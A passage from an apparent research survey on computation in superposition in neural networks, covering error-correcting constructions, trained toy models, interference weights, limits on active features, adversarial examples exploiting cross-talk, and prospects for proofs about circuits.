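Hänni and colleagues stop cross-talk from growing by placing an error-correction layer after each layer that computes ANDs. This layer reads every feature and adds it, with random signs, to about √(d/k) randomly chosen neurons, where k is the number of active features. Without noise, the total arriving at each neuron would be a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1. The layer rounds the total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2 using a staircase function made of eight ReLUs. Rounding completely removes noise smaller than 1/3. The next layer recovers each feature by multiplying the values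 of its neurons by the matching signs and averaging them.

Rounding can fail if the noise on a neuron exceeds 1/3, or if three or more active features share a neuron and their total falls outside the range of the staircase. Such collisions are rare when few features are active. The collisions and the ordinary overlap between the new feature directions leave an output error of about √(k/d), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the size of the incoming error within the permitted range.

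This is a contract of the kind described earlier. It assumes that every incoming readout is within some ε of the true value and guarantees that every outgoing one is within a smaller error. Hänni and colleagues note that a guarantee is empty if no activation vector can satisfy its assumption. Here the incoming error must be below about d^(1/4)/(n^(1/2)k^(1/4)), up to logarithmic factors. For fixed k, the AND layer leaves an error of about 1/√d, which meets the condition only if d is larger than about n^(2/3). This requirement gives the exponent 2/3 in their theorem about deep networks.

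At the sizes used earlier (n = 65,536, d = 4,096 and k = 10), each neuron in the correction layer adds up roughly 320 readouts. If each readout has an error of about 0.05, which is typical of random directions, the total noise is about 0.9. This exceeds the limit of 1/3, so rounding fails. Typical noise falls to 1/3 at a width of about 15,000, and the layer needs to be wider still to keep most neurons safely within the limit.

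The theorem covers Boolean circuits whose depth grows as any power of n, on inputs that keep at most k features active in every layer of the circuit. The network has twice as many layers as the circuit. The "negligible" fraction of inputs the theorem excludes is smaller than any power of 1/n. The technical appendix defines this fraction as a probability over the random choice of the network's weights, with the input fixed beforehand. The same probability therefore applies even if an opponent chooses the input, provided they have not seen the weights. For a fixed k, the previous section's counting argument for the universal AND layer also shows that some choice of weights works for every k-sparse input. However, the paper only sketches the proof for deep networks.

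Adler and Shavit go further in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, where the ReLUs that end each round of their construction remove the error entirely. At the chosen width, the noise on each neuron is below 1/4 before those ReLUs act, which is small enough for them to restore every value exactly. The next round therefore starts without error, so cross-talk does not accumulate with depth.

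The limit of two active features must hold in every round. Two active features can make at most one AND true, so a second round that only combines the first round's ANDs would have at most one active input, and none of its own ANDs could be true. A useful deep computation must therefore also copy some features forward, or use the much wider version that allows more active features.

### One circuit at a time, in blocks

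A block-structured construction avoids error without rounding, and it works for continuous values. It assumes that exactly one circuit is active on each input. The layer has d/w blocks of w neurons, and each circuit corresponds to an ordered pair of blocks, i and j. That allows (d/w)² circuits, or 62,500 with d = 1,000 and w = 4. The computation then goes back and forth between the two blocks:

1. The network loads the circuit's input into block i. Some extra neurons hold labels for i and j.
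2. The label for j sends a large negative input to every block except j, so the ReLUs silence all the others. Block j computes the circuit's first layer from the values in block i.
3. In the next layer the roles are swapped, and block i computes the circuit's second layer from the values in block j.
4. The blocks continue to alternate until the circuit is finished, and a last layer moves the result to a fixed output position.

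In each layer, the weights from block i to block j belong to only one circuit, so no two circuits share connections within a layer. The 62,500 circuits have 16 weights each per layer, which adds up to one million, the number of connections between two layers of 1,000 neurons. The labels take 258 extra neurons, and loading and unloading take two extra layers. A test of a slightly less compact version packed 16,384 random circuits of width 8 into one layer of 1,280 neurons. The test did not chain several layers, but the output has the same format as the input, so one layer can feed the next.

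Only one circuit can be active at a time, because if two were active, each one's label would silence the blocks the other needs. The input must also specify which circuit to run, so any part of the network that determines this needs its own guarantee.

The table compares the four methods. Widths leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Values it can carry | Active at once | Width needed | Strength of the guarantee |
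|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits that ignore small errors when inactive | Any | z circuits | zw√T for T circuits | Estimates of typical and worst-case error |
| Error-correction layers | 0 or 1 | k features | n^(2/3)k² for n features | All but a negligible fraction of inputs, with the deep proof only sketched |
| Exact re-encoding | 0 or 1 | Two features, or more at exponential cost | √n′ for n′ ANDs | Exact on every permitted input |
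| Alternating blocks | Any | One circuit | w√T for T circuits | Exact on every permitted input |

Only the method in the top row applies to a circuit that handles continuous values while other circuits are active. Its error grows with depth even when the suppression works, so a contract for such a circuit has to specify how many layers the contract holds for.

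## What trained networks have been found to do

The constructions in the last two sections share neurons because a designer set the weights that way. Training only adjusts weights to lower an average loss, so it could produce the same kind of sharing, another kind or none. Most experiments on this question use small networks and artificial tasks, where the experimenter can trace what each neuron contributes. A few use language models, where researchers have to estimate the features.

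### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network to perform more computations than it has neurons, to test a method for splitting weights into separate mechanisms. The network has 100 input features, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. Each feature has its own fixed random direction in a vector of 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads this vector and adds its output back to it. The network's output for feature i is the projection of the resulting vector onto that feature's direction, and the training target was fᵢ + ReLU(fᵢ), where fᵢ is the feature's input value. Since the vector already carries fᵢ, the neurons only have to supply ReLU(fᵢ).

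The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has a mean squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed all 100 functions. Braun and colleagues were not sure that this was computation in superposition, because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than it should. They called it "compressed computation" instead.

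Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to cross-talk in the network's own input. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions have an overlap of about 0.03, so the readout of fᵢ contains some cross-talk. To reach the target, the neurons have to produce ReLU(fᵢ) and also cancel this cross-talk. The team showed that the network is equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons trained on

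y = ReLU(f) + Mf

where M is a 100 × 100 table with zeros on the diagonal and the negatives of the overlaps elsewhere. With M set to zero and sparse inputs, the network did no better than the baseline. A network that had trained with the mixing term Mf fell back to the baseline's loss as soon as training continued without it. When the team filled M with random numbers of typical size σ, the loss fell as σ rose to about 0.03 and then climbed again.

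A calculation for inputs with one active feature shows how noise in the target can lower the loss. When feature i is positive, the outputs are fᵢ times column i of a 100 × 100 table, and 50 neurons can only produce a table of rank 50 or less. Without mixing, the ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its squared entries add up to 100, and the best table of rank 50 has a squared error of 50, which equals the baseline's loss. So without mixing, no arrangement of 50 neurons can beat the baseline's squared error on these inputs.

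With mixing, the ideal table is the identity plus M, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. A table of rank 50 can fit the stretched half and lose less on the shrunken half. But mixing also adds loss when the active feature is negative. The trained neurons read features with mostly non-negative weights, so they do not activate in that case, and the network misses the whole mixing term. For a symmetric random M, the lowest possible loss is smallest at σ ≈ 0.028, where it is about 0.063. The overlaps in the original network have a typical size of 0.032, close to this optimum. Braun and colleagues had chosen 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the baseline at that size.

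Shi and colleagues note that each curve in this study comes from a single training run. The mechanism also remains partly unexplained. Bhagat and colleagues built weights from M alone that beat the baseline over a range of σ but did not match the trained network's loss. With M at zero, the network did beat the baseline on dense inputs, where each feature is active at least 20% of the time. It did so without superposition, by giving half the features a neuron each and adding a constant offset to the outputs of the others.

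### Changing the loss

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the path that copies the input and trained 50 neurons to output ReLU(fᵢ) for 100 features, with two features active on average. Under squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well.

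They measured evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the 100 per-feature errors by their mean. This ratio was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8. These values changed by at most 0.003 between runs. On the fourth-power loss, the solution that handles only half the features was 28 times worse than the trained network.

The rank argument from the storage section explains why the exponent matters. Suppose one feature is active with value 1, and each output responds to its own feature with strength s. With 100 features and 50 neurons, the squared responses of an output to the other 99 features must add up to at least s² on average. The squared error per feature is therefore at least (1 − s)² + s², which is never below 1/2. Ignoring half the features also gives 1/2, so sharing gains nothing. For the fourth power, spreading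 the cross-talk evenly gives

(1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99

which is smallest at s ≈ 0.82, where it is 0.006. Ignoring half the features still gives 1/2. The trained network responded to each feature with a strength of about 0.81. A circuit that reads these outputs therefore has to measure its margin from a signal of 0.81 instead of 1.

The network represents each feature by a code, a small set of neurons to which the feature connects strongly. Each code has 5 to 7 neurons. A feature's input weights are about 0.34 to the neurons in its code and about −0.02 to all others. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes, so two features share about half a neuron on average. To check whether the code identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the neuron values that one feature produces and placed them on a second feature's code neurons. In every pair with codes of equal length, the strongest output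 was then the second feature's.

A simplified network that kept the codes but replaced all the weights with three fitted numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network. Randomly drawn codes gave a loss 1.9 times that of the trained network, while the best designed code, whose overlaps were reduced by repeated swaps, gave 1.12 times. The exact choice of neurons therefore matters little as long as the codes have little overlap.

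This resembles the random wiring of Hänni and colleagues' universal AND layer, although the trained network handles continuous values in a single layer and has no error correction. A verifier can't substitute the three-number version for the trained network, because a proof has to use the actual weights, and the strong ones vary by about 17% around their mean for reasons that are only partly understood.

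The loss also had a large effect on the amount of cross-talk in the 400 small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained. The average squared cross-talk of the best linear readout was 19 to 32 times the Welch floor after squared-error training, and within 0.02% of the floor after fourth-power training. Networks trained on squared error can still store features in superposition, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did, but those networks had a bias and a ReLU on each output. The compressed-computation network has neither, so all the cross-talk counts as error.

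Language models minimise cross-entropy rather than either of these losses. Cross-entropy compares the predicted probabilities of words with the words that actually occur. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, trained a small network on a closely related loss. The network was given a few tokens from a large vocabulary and had to assign equal probability to each of them and none to the rest.

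The network learned a random set of neurons for each token. Its hidden layer marks every neuron that belongs to at least one of the given tokens, and a token's output is high when all of its neurons are marked. This scheme is called a Bloom filter. It never misses a token that is present, but it wrongly includes an absent one if the given tokens cover all its neurons.

For example, suppose a layer has 500 neurons, each token uses 15 of them, and 20 tokens are present. The filter wrongly includes any particular absent token with a probability of about 8 in a million. Doubling both the width and the number of neurons per token reduces this to about 6 in 100 billion. But 15 tokens that each share a different neuron with the absent token will always cause the error, and such a combination is easy to find in a large vocabulary. A network of this kind can therefore have a strong high-probability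 guarantee without having a uniform one. Gibson did not fully explain the trained network, and notes that there is no evidence that language models use this scheme.

### Reading logic from the weights

Adler and Shavit's design for computing chosen ANDs sends both inputs of an AND to the same set of neurons, called its channel. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) investigated whether training produces the same arrangement. Their main example is a network with 16 true-or-false inputs, 16 neurons and one output, which learned to detect whether both inputs are true in at least one of eight fixed pairs.

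The team examined only the weights, not activations. For each pair of inputs, they compared the two inputs' weights to the neurons that push the output up, and found them nearly identical. Inputs 3 and 11, for instance, both connect positively to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each of these neurons has a negative bias, so it responds much more strongly when both inputs are true, which makes it an approximate AND gate.

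The channels overlap, and neuron 4 serves four of the eight pairs. Inputs 3 and 4 are not a pair, but when they are true, neurons 0 and 4 both produce a false signal. Neuron 3 also responds to this combination, but it pushes the output down and cancels the false signal. When inputs 3 and 11 are true, neuron 3 contributes little because its weights for them have opposite signs. An interpreter who defined the circuit for inputs 3 and 11 as the six neurons in their channel would therefore leave out a neuron that helps prevent false alarms.

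For formulas of this kind, a simple rule recovers the pairs from the first layer's weights. It matches each input with the one whose absolute weights correlate most closely with its own. The rule found nearly every pair whenever the network had enough training data to learn the formula well. This helps verification by identifying a candidate circuit without sampling inputs, but a proof that the circuit works is still necessary.

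The network had enough neurons to give each pair its own, but training still produced overlapping channels. Adler and colleagues suggest that this happened because far more solutions have overlapping channels than separate ones, so training is more likely to reach an overlapping one. Having enough neurons therefore doesn't guarantee that circuits will be separate.

These networks did not compute many more functions than they had neurons. In a larger experiment, the team trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons on formulas with 32 inputs. Each formula was an OR of between 2 and 64 ANDs, and each AND had four inputs. At all three network sizes, training error began to build up when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. The theoretical constructions compute far more functions than they have neurons, but they assume that very few features are active. In this experiment, at least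 four of the 32 inputs were true in each example, and the false examples had three of the four inputs of some AND set to true. The limit applies to that setting and does not show what training can achieve on sparse inputs.

Training can also spread a computation over most of a layer. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied one-layer networks trained to compute every pairwise AND and found that wider networks distributed each AND over as many neurons as possible, which reduced the error. In the universal construction, by contrast, each pair uses only the few neurons that its members happen to share. To isolate one AND in the trained network, a verifier would have to include most of the layer, so checking circuits separately would save much less work.

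### Connections that serve no purpose

In a larger network, nobody knows the task of each circuit in advance. Researchers usually start with estimated features and work out how those in one layer affect those in the next. They calculate the strength of the connection between each pair of features from the features' directions and the weights between the layers. The resulting table of lifted weights describes the network in terms of features instead of neurons.

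In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that many entries in this table have no function. If both layers have more features than dimensions, the connections between their features are in superposition too, and unrelated features end up with nonzero connections. They call these connections interference weights.

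The triangle of three features in a plane shows how this happens. Suppose the plane carries the features between two layers, and the network's only job is to copy them. The lifted weight from each feature to itself is 1, and to each other feature it is −1/2. The weights of 1 do the copying, while the weights of −1/2 are there only because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other.

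Olah and colleagues trained a copying network with 100 features in 20 dimensions from two different random initialisations. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. An earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model found a similar pattern, which suggests that interference weights occur outside toy networks. Olah and colleagues describe all their claims as preliminary and low-confidence.

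It discusses several ways to separate the two kinds of weight.

| Test | A weight counts as useful if | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | It remains when training can adjust the lifted weights directly, without squeezing them into fewer dimensions | The whole table has to be stored and trained on a large amount of data |
| Removal | The loss rises when it is set to zero | One loss measurement for every pair of features |
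| Size | It is large | Useful and interference weights can be the same size |
| Average effect | It contributes a lot on typical inputs, with or without extra weight for strongly active targets | Only a stand-in for retraining or removal |
| Frequency | It contributes on many inputs | Only a stand-in for retraining or removal |

Retraining and removal follow directly from a definition of interference weights, but they take too much computation for large models. Anthropic trains sets of tens of millions of features, and even ten million features in each of two layers give 100 trillion pairs. The other tests take little computation. Olah and colleagues judged each of them in the toy network by how much useful effect on the loss it kept, and selecting weights this way looked promising. But in a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated circuit, the useful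 and interference weights overlapped in size, so a cut-off based on size would delete some useful weights and keep some interference weights.

Deleting interference weights may be reasonable for an interpreter who wants to know what the network learned to do. Olah and colleagues think these weights quite likely matter less than useful weights for questions about a model's alignment, though they are not fully convinced. They still regard interference weights as real, because the weights affect the network's output, and they mention a hypothesis that the weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail.

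A verifier can't ignore the interference weights. If features 1 and 2 of the triangle are both active at value 1, the table without interference weights gives feature 1 a readout of 1, but the real network gives 1/2. A detector with a threshold of 3/4 would fire according to that table but not in the real network. A correct proof based on the table may therefore not hold for the real network.

The removal test doesn't solve this problem, because it measures the average loss. In the copying network with 100 features, each feature is active on 2% of inputs, so two particular features are active together on about 1 input in 2,500. An interference weight between them can therefore have almost no effect on the loss. But by the Welch bound, the typical size of interference weights in 20 dimensions is at least 0.2 times that of the useful ones. If five other features with weights of −0.2 to the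 same target are active together, they cancel the whole signal.

A verifier can replace the interference weights with a bound on their combined effect. For a linear connection, the earlier bound on stored features still applies if the k largest interference weights into the target replace the k largest overlaps. Their sum is then the δ in the circuit's contract. The proof is sound however the weights are classified as useful or accidental, though the bound grows if a test wrongly labels a useful weight as interference.

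### Evidence from language models

All the networks described so far in this section are toy models, except Anthropic's one-layer language model. In large language models, researchers can't compare a circuit with known features, so they look for indirect signs that the model computes in superposition, such as error correction. A network that corrects errors should respond when its activation moves along a feature's direction, and should suppress movement spread over many directions, because such movement looks like cross-talk.

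Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six language models with about 2 to 9 billion weights. They rotated the activation vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction and recorded how much the activation near the end of the model changed. Small rotations had little effect, but the effect grew sharply at larger angles. For each direction, they measured the angle at which the change passed a set threshold. They repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions to see whether a mixture needed a larger angle to pass the threshold.

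They summarised each pair of directions with an exponent. An exponent of 2 means that only the overall size of the movement matters once the two directions are scaled to be equally sensitive. A higher exponent means that a mixture needs a larger push than either direction alone. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the extra push grows with the exponent, up to 41%.

| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Mean exponent | Extra push for an equal mixture |
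|---|---|---|
| Differences between prompts that contrast in one concept, such as gender | 2.42 | 6% |
| Directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 4% |
| Directions chosen to have a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 3% |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 0.8% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The exponents for concept directions were also above 2 in the other five models and when the team changed the layers, the threshold and the source of the text. The difference from random directions therefore looks reliable, but it is small, perhaps partly because the chosen directions only approximate the model's true features. In a toy network with known features and built-in error correction, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with an overlap of about 0.8 with the true ones.

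The result has other possible explanations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the flat response to small rotations could come from a general robustness that training produces, without any correction of individual features. The model might also push unusual activations back towards their normal range. Their early search for the directions with the highest exponents found some that did not behave like features, so a high exponent alone does not identify a feature. The rotation experiment doesn't show how much of an error any layer removes, so a proof can't use it to bound the growth of cross-talk from layer to layer.

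Borobia and colleagues' measurements of published feature directions come closer to measuring cross-talk itself. The excess over random directions, described earlier, varies with layer depth but not with the number of directions in the set. But the cross-talk in a particular circuit's readouts depends on the features' values on real text and on how often particular features occur together, and these measurements include neither.

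## Whether a limit on simultaneously active features can be assumed

Nearly every useful bound so far assumes that at most k features are active at once. The high-probability bounds also assume that the contributions of active features mostly cancel. In the example layer with 65,536 features and 4,096 dimensions, the kμ certificate covers at most 33 active features. If an input activates 50, a contract that relies on the certificate does not cover that input. A verifier therefore needs a reason to believe that the limit holds for the network in question.

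### Counting active features

A trained network's true features are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a learned dictionary, usually a sparse autoencoder, and count how many dictionary features are nonzero on each input. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, did this for ResNet18, an image classifier, on 100,000 images. The average count ranged from 33 to 126, depending on the layer. For the layer that averaged 126, their standard error implies a standard deviation of about 21 between images. A limit of 126 on that layer would therefore exclude about half of the images, and a limit that admits nearly all of them would have to be close to 200.

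The count also depends on how the researcher trains the dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a test with 50 known features, of which 11 are active on average. Autoencoders that used 11 features per input learned the true features exactly. With 5, they merged features that tend to occur together, and with 18 they also learned mixtures. Nobody knows the right setting for a real network in advance. Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active on every input, so their count reflects the researcher's choice and isn't evidence about the network.

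Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can split one network feature into several, which inflates the feature count. They also cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features.

Another difficulty is deciding how large a value must be to count as active. The certificate comes from a more basic inequality that needs no such cut-off:

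|cᵢ| ≤ μ × (the sum of |fⱼ| over every other feature j)

Suppose μ is 0.0151, the Welch floor for the example layer. Twenty features with value 1 can shift a readout by up to 0.30, while 2,000 features with value 0.1 can shift it by up to 3.0, even though both groups add about the same length to the activation vector. A count that excludes values up to 0.1 would include none of the 2,000. A contract is safer if it limits the sum of the features' absolute values instead of the number of active features.

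### The part a dictionary leaves out

A dictionary never reconstructs an activation vector perfectly. The remainder, called the residual, also contributes to every readout, and its contribution can be as large as its full length. Suppose 100 features have value 1 and nearly perpendicular directions, so the squared length of the activation vector is about 100. If the dictionary accounts for 90% of that, the residual has a squared length of about 10 and a length of about 3.2.

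A residual pointing in a random direction would typically shift a readout by 0.05, but one pointing along the readout direction would shift it by 3.2, about 13 times the AND gate's tolerance of 0.25. To keep the worst-case shift below that tolerance, the dictionary would have to account for more than 99.94% of the vector's squared length. The claim that at most 100 features are active therefore assumes both that at most 100 listed features are active and that the rest of the vector has little effect on the circuit's readouts. A small count of listed features doesn't make the second assumption more likely, because the residual may consist of unlisted features.

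Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured how much the residual matters in a large image model. They took published autoencoders with 49,152 features for layers of 768 dimensions, and replaced the activations of one layer at a time with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which discards the residual. On images that the model had originally classified correctly, accuracy was 99% after a replacement at layer 2, 5 or 8, but 86% at layer 11. The 99% figures show that the residual at those layers rarely decides the answer on ordinary images, but they do not bound its effect on a particular readout.

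### When active features push the same way

The estimate that cross-talk grows like √k assumes that the sign of each contribution is random and independent of the others. In a trained network, the weights fix the sign of every overlap, and only the choice of active features varies from input to input. Related features tend to occur together, so their contributions can have the same sign.

For example, suppose every other feature overlaps a target feature by 0.0151 or −0.0151, and half of the inputs are sports reports and half are contracts. Each active feature has a two-thirds chance of overlapping the target positively in a sports report and a one-third chance in a contract. A sports report with 100 active features then has about 67 that push the readout up and 33 that push it down, which shifts the readout up by about 0.5. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) cross-talk over all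 inputs.

| Active features k | Independent signs | Sports reports and contracts | All signs equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 5.1 | 15 |

With independent signs, ten times as many active features give about three times the cross-talk. With the mixture of texts, going from 100 to 1,000 active features multiplies cross-talk by nearly ten, so it grows almost in proportion to k. At k = 100, the share of inputs with cross-talk above 0.5 is about 1 in 1,000 with independent signs and about half with the mixture. Someone who looked only at the overlaps might not notice a problem, because positive and negative signs can be equally common across the whole set of features.

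Training sometimes arranges features so that those active together don't interfere. Elhage and colleagues found that features which occur together often had directions at right angles, and Stevinson and colleagues saw the same when they coupled pairs of inputs in a toy classifier. But this depends on how much room the layer has. In another experiment by Elhage and colleagues, with three correlated pairs of features, very sparse features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side, so their overlap was positive. When the features were less sparse, each pair collapsed into a single direction that stored only the sum of its two members. The readout of feature a is then (a + b)/2. This is correct when both features equal 1, although half of it comes from b. When only b is present, with value 1, the readout is 0.5 instead of 0.

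Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that overlaps of this kind can help a network on real text. They represented each passage of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as a list of which of 10,000 common words it contained. An autoencoder with a ReLU output compressed each list to between a few hundred and a thousand dimensions, then reconstructed it. The features were the words, so the team knew every feature and its true value.

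The word "Beatles" is too rare for the network to give it close to a full dimension. The network reconstructed it very poorly when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, words such as the band members' surnames raised its readout, and the reconstruction was better than for the word alone in 81% of the validation passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU usually suppressed the false signal. The months of the year formed a circle, with no two at right angles, but a linear decoder recovered 98% of their variance.

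Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights required. Storing n features with directions of length one requires squared weights that add up to about n. If the data vary mainly along d combinations of features, the network can store those combinations with squared weights that add up to only d. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours overlaps between related features, as does a narrow layer. The experiment covers storage in a simple autoencoder, and the team cannot fully explain when helpful overlaps prevail over filtering.

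The contract form used so far fails on ordinary inputs for a feature such as "Beatles", because it treats cross-talk as an error that must stay below δ, and here cross-talk supplies most of the signal. A verifier who set all the other features to zero would conclude that the readout doesn't work. A correct contract would have to state which other words must be present and still limit how far those words can raise the readout when "Beatles" is absent.

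### Inputs chosen to break the assumption

The examples so far involve ordinary data, but cross-talk also offers an obvious way to construct adversarial examples. Suppose an attacker can change all the feature values slightly, so that the vector of changes has Euclidean length λ. The change that moves a feature's readout the most is proportional to that feature's row in the table of overlaps. By the rank argument from the storage section, the squares in such a row add up to at least n/d on average, so the readout moves by about λ√(n/d), compared with λ without superposition.

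In the example layer, √(n/d) is 4. Suppose an input has ten active features of value 1, and the attacker's budget is a tenth of the input's length, or 0.32. The readout then moves by about 1.3, more than a full signal. No feature other than the target changes by more than 0.0012, so a counter that ignored values below 0.01 would count 11 active features, well within the certificate's limit of 33. However, the sum of absolute values rises from 10 to about 88, so a contract limiting that sum would correctly exclude this input. If feature values can't be negative, the attacker can use only the positive overlaps, but the readout still moves by about 0.9.

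Elhage and colleagues tested attacks of this type on their toy networks, changing inputs by up to a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain such examples without it.

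Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a more standard attack that follows the gradient of the loss. They trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity and again found that vulnerability increased with superposition. The exception was a dip when the features formed opposed pairs, which limit each readout to one source of cross-talk. They then used adversarial training, which mixes clean and attacked inputs. The resulting networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones, and in the pair they compared closely, the ordinary network's average overlap was about twice the robust one's.

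In ResNet18 they counted active dictionary features on clean and attacked images.

| Part of ResNet18 | Clean images | One-step attack | Repeated-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Layer 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Layer 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Layer 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Layer 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

An attacked image can therefore far exceed a limit that nearly every clean image satisfies, even if it looks the same to a person as a clean one. The feature counts come from autoencoders, which may behave differently on attacked images, so part of the rise could be an artefact. Gorton and Lewis also could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether it caused the vulnerability there.

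Stevinson and colleagues tested how closely attacks follow the overlaps. In their toy task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network passes this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They proved that the best attack changes each input feature in proportion to the overlap between that feature's direction and the difference between the directions of the wrong and right classes. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of zero.

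The table shows the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Ordinary mistakes also lower these figures. With one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

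An attacker may not need access to the network's weights. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same kind of data from different random starting points, then tested attacks made for one network on the other. When the inputs were uncorrelated, 5% of the attacks also worked on the other network. When correlations across all the classes forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% did. Training on similar data can therefore give an attacker a good copy of the overlaps. This weakens a guarantee like that of Hänni and colleagues for deep networks, which holds against an attacker who has not seen the randomly chosen weights.

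### Other sources of vulnerability

Removing superposition would not necessarily make a network safe to reason about, because adversarial examples can have other causes. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They inserted a narrow layer before the output of an image classifier and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When the layer had two dimensions, an attack's effects on the classes not directly involved had a correlation of 0.89 with the effects predicted from the overlaps between classes in that layer. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16. But accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The remaining vulnerability could come from superposition in earlier layers or from something else.

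A rival explanation is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the right answer but that a small change can destroy. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, links the two accounts in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. He made 30 features strong and gave the other 70 values thirty times smaller. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tried, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of them. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store. However, the set-up makes this result likely, because the attacks had a length of roughly 1 and no weak feature exceeded 0.2, so an attack could easily overwhelm any of them.

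*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. The paper measured each dictionary feature's share of the total activation over many inputs and converted these shares into an effective number of features, which equals the actual number when all shares are the same. For simple tasks and networks with ample capacity, adversarial training increased this number while making the network more robust. For complex tasks or small networks, adversarial training reduced the number. Because the measure covers a whole dataset and does not give the number of features active on any one input, neither result settles whether robust networks satisfy a limit on k.

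### Where the assumption can come from

An ordinary network doesn't enforce a limit on active features, so a contract that assumes one needs separate justification. One option is to prove the limit for the parts of the network that write the features. The proof must also cover features that should be absent, because if each of the 65,536 features in the example layer leaked only 0.001, the leaks could shift a single readout by about 1. The upstream circuits therefore need the clause from the previous discussion of deep networks, that an inactive circuit outputs exactly zero.

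Some architectures make part of this proof easier. A layer that kept only the k largest feature values would have at most k active features. Elhage and colleagues discuss mixture-of-experts networks, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each input. This limits how many blocks can write to the shared vector, but each block may still write many features at once.

A second option is to check the assumption while the network runs and reject any input that violates it. The guarantee is then that the circuit handles each input correctly or the check rejects it. If the ResNet18 counts at layer 4 are roughly normally distributed, a limit of 200 would accept nearly all clean images and reject nearly all images from the repeated-step attack. It would also accept almost every image from the one-step attack, which raised the average count only from 126 to 128. An attacker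 who knew the limit could also search for changes that keep the count below it. Checking the sum of feature values and the residual's effect on the circuit's own readouts would be closer to what the proof requires, but it would still rely on the dictionary to separate signal from cross-talk in the readouts.

The remaining option is to restrict the contract to a stated set of inputs. If the set consists of all inputs with at most k active features, checking whether an input belongs to it requires a complete list of features. If the set is instead defined on the raw input, such as every image within a fixed distance of a given one, anyone can check membership. But the verifier must then compute what activations those inputs can produce, which means analysing the layers that the contract was meant to leave out, and the result covers only the chosen neighbourhoods.

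## Proofs and estimates made from trained weights

A proof that starts from a network's raw inputs and actual weights doesn't have to assume a limit on how many features are active, because the weights determine which features each input activates. However, such a proof can be too long to be practical. If there are finitely many inputs, running the network on all of them proves exactly how well it performs, but only tiny networks have few enough inputs for this. Gross and colleagues investigated whether understanding the algorithm a network implements can shorten the proof.

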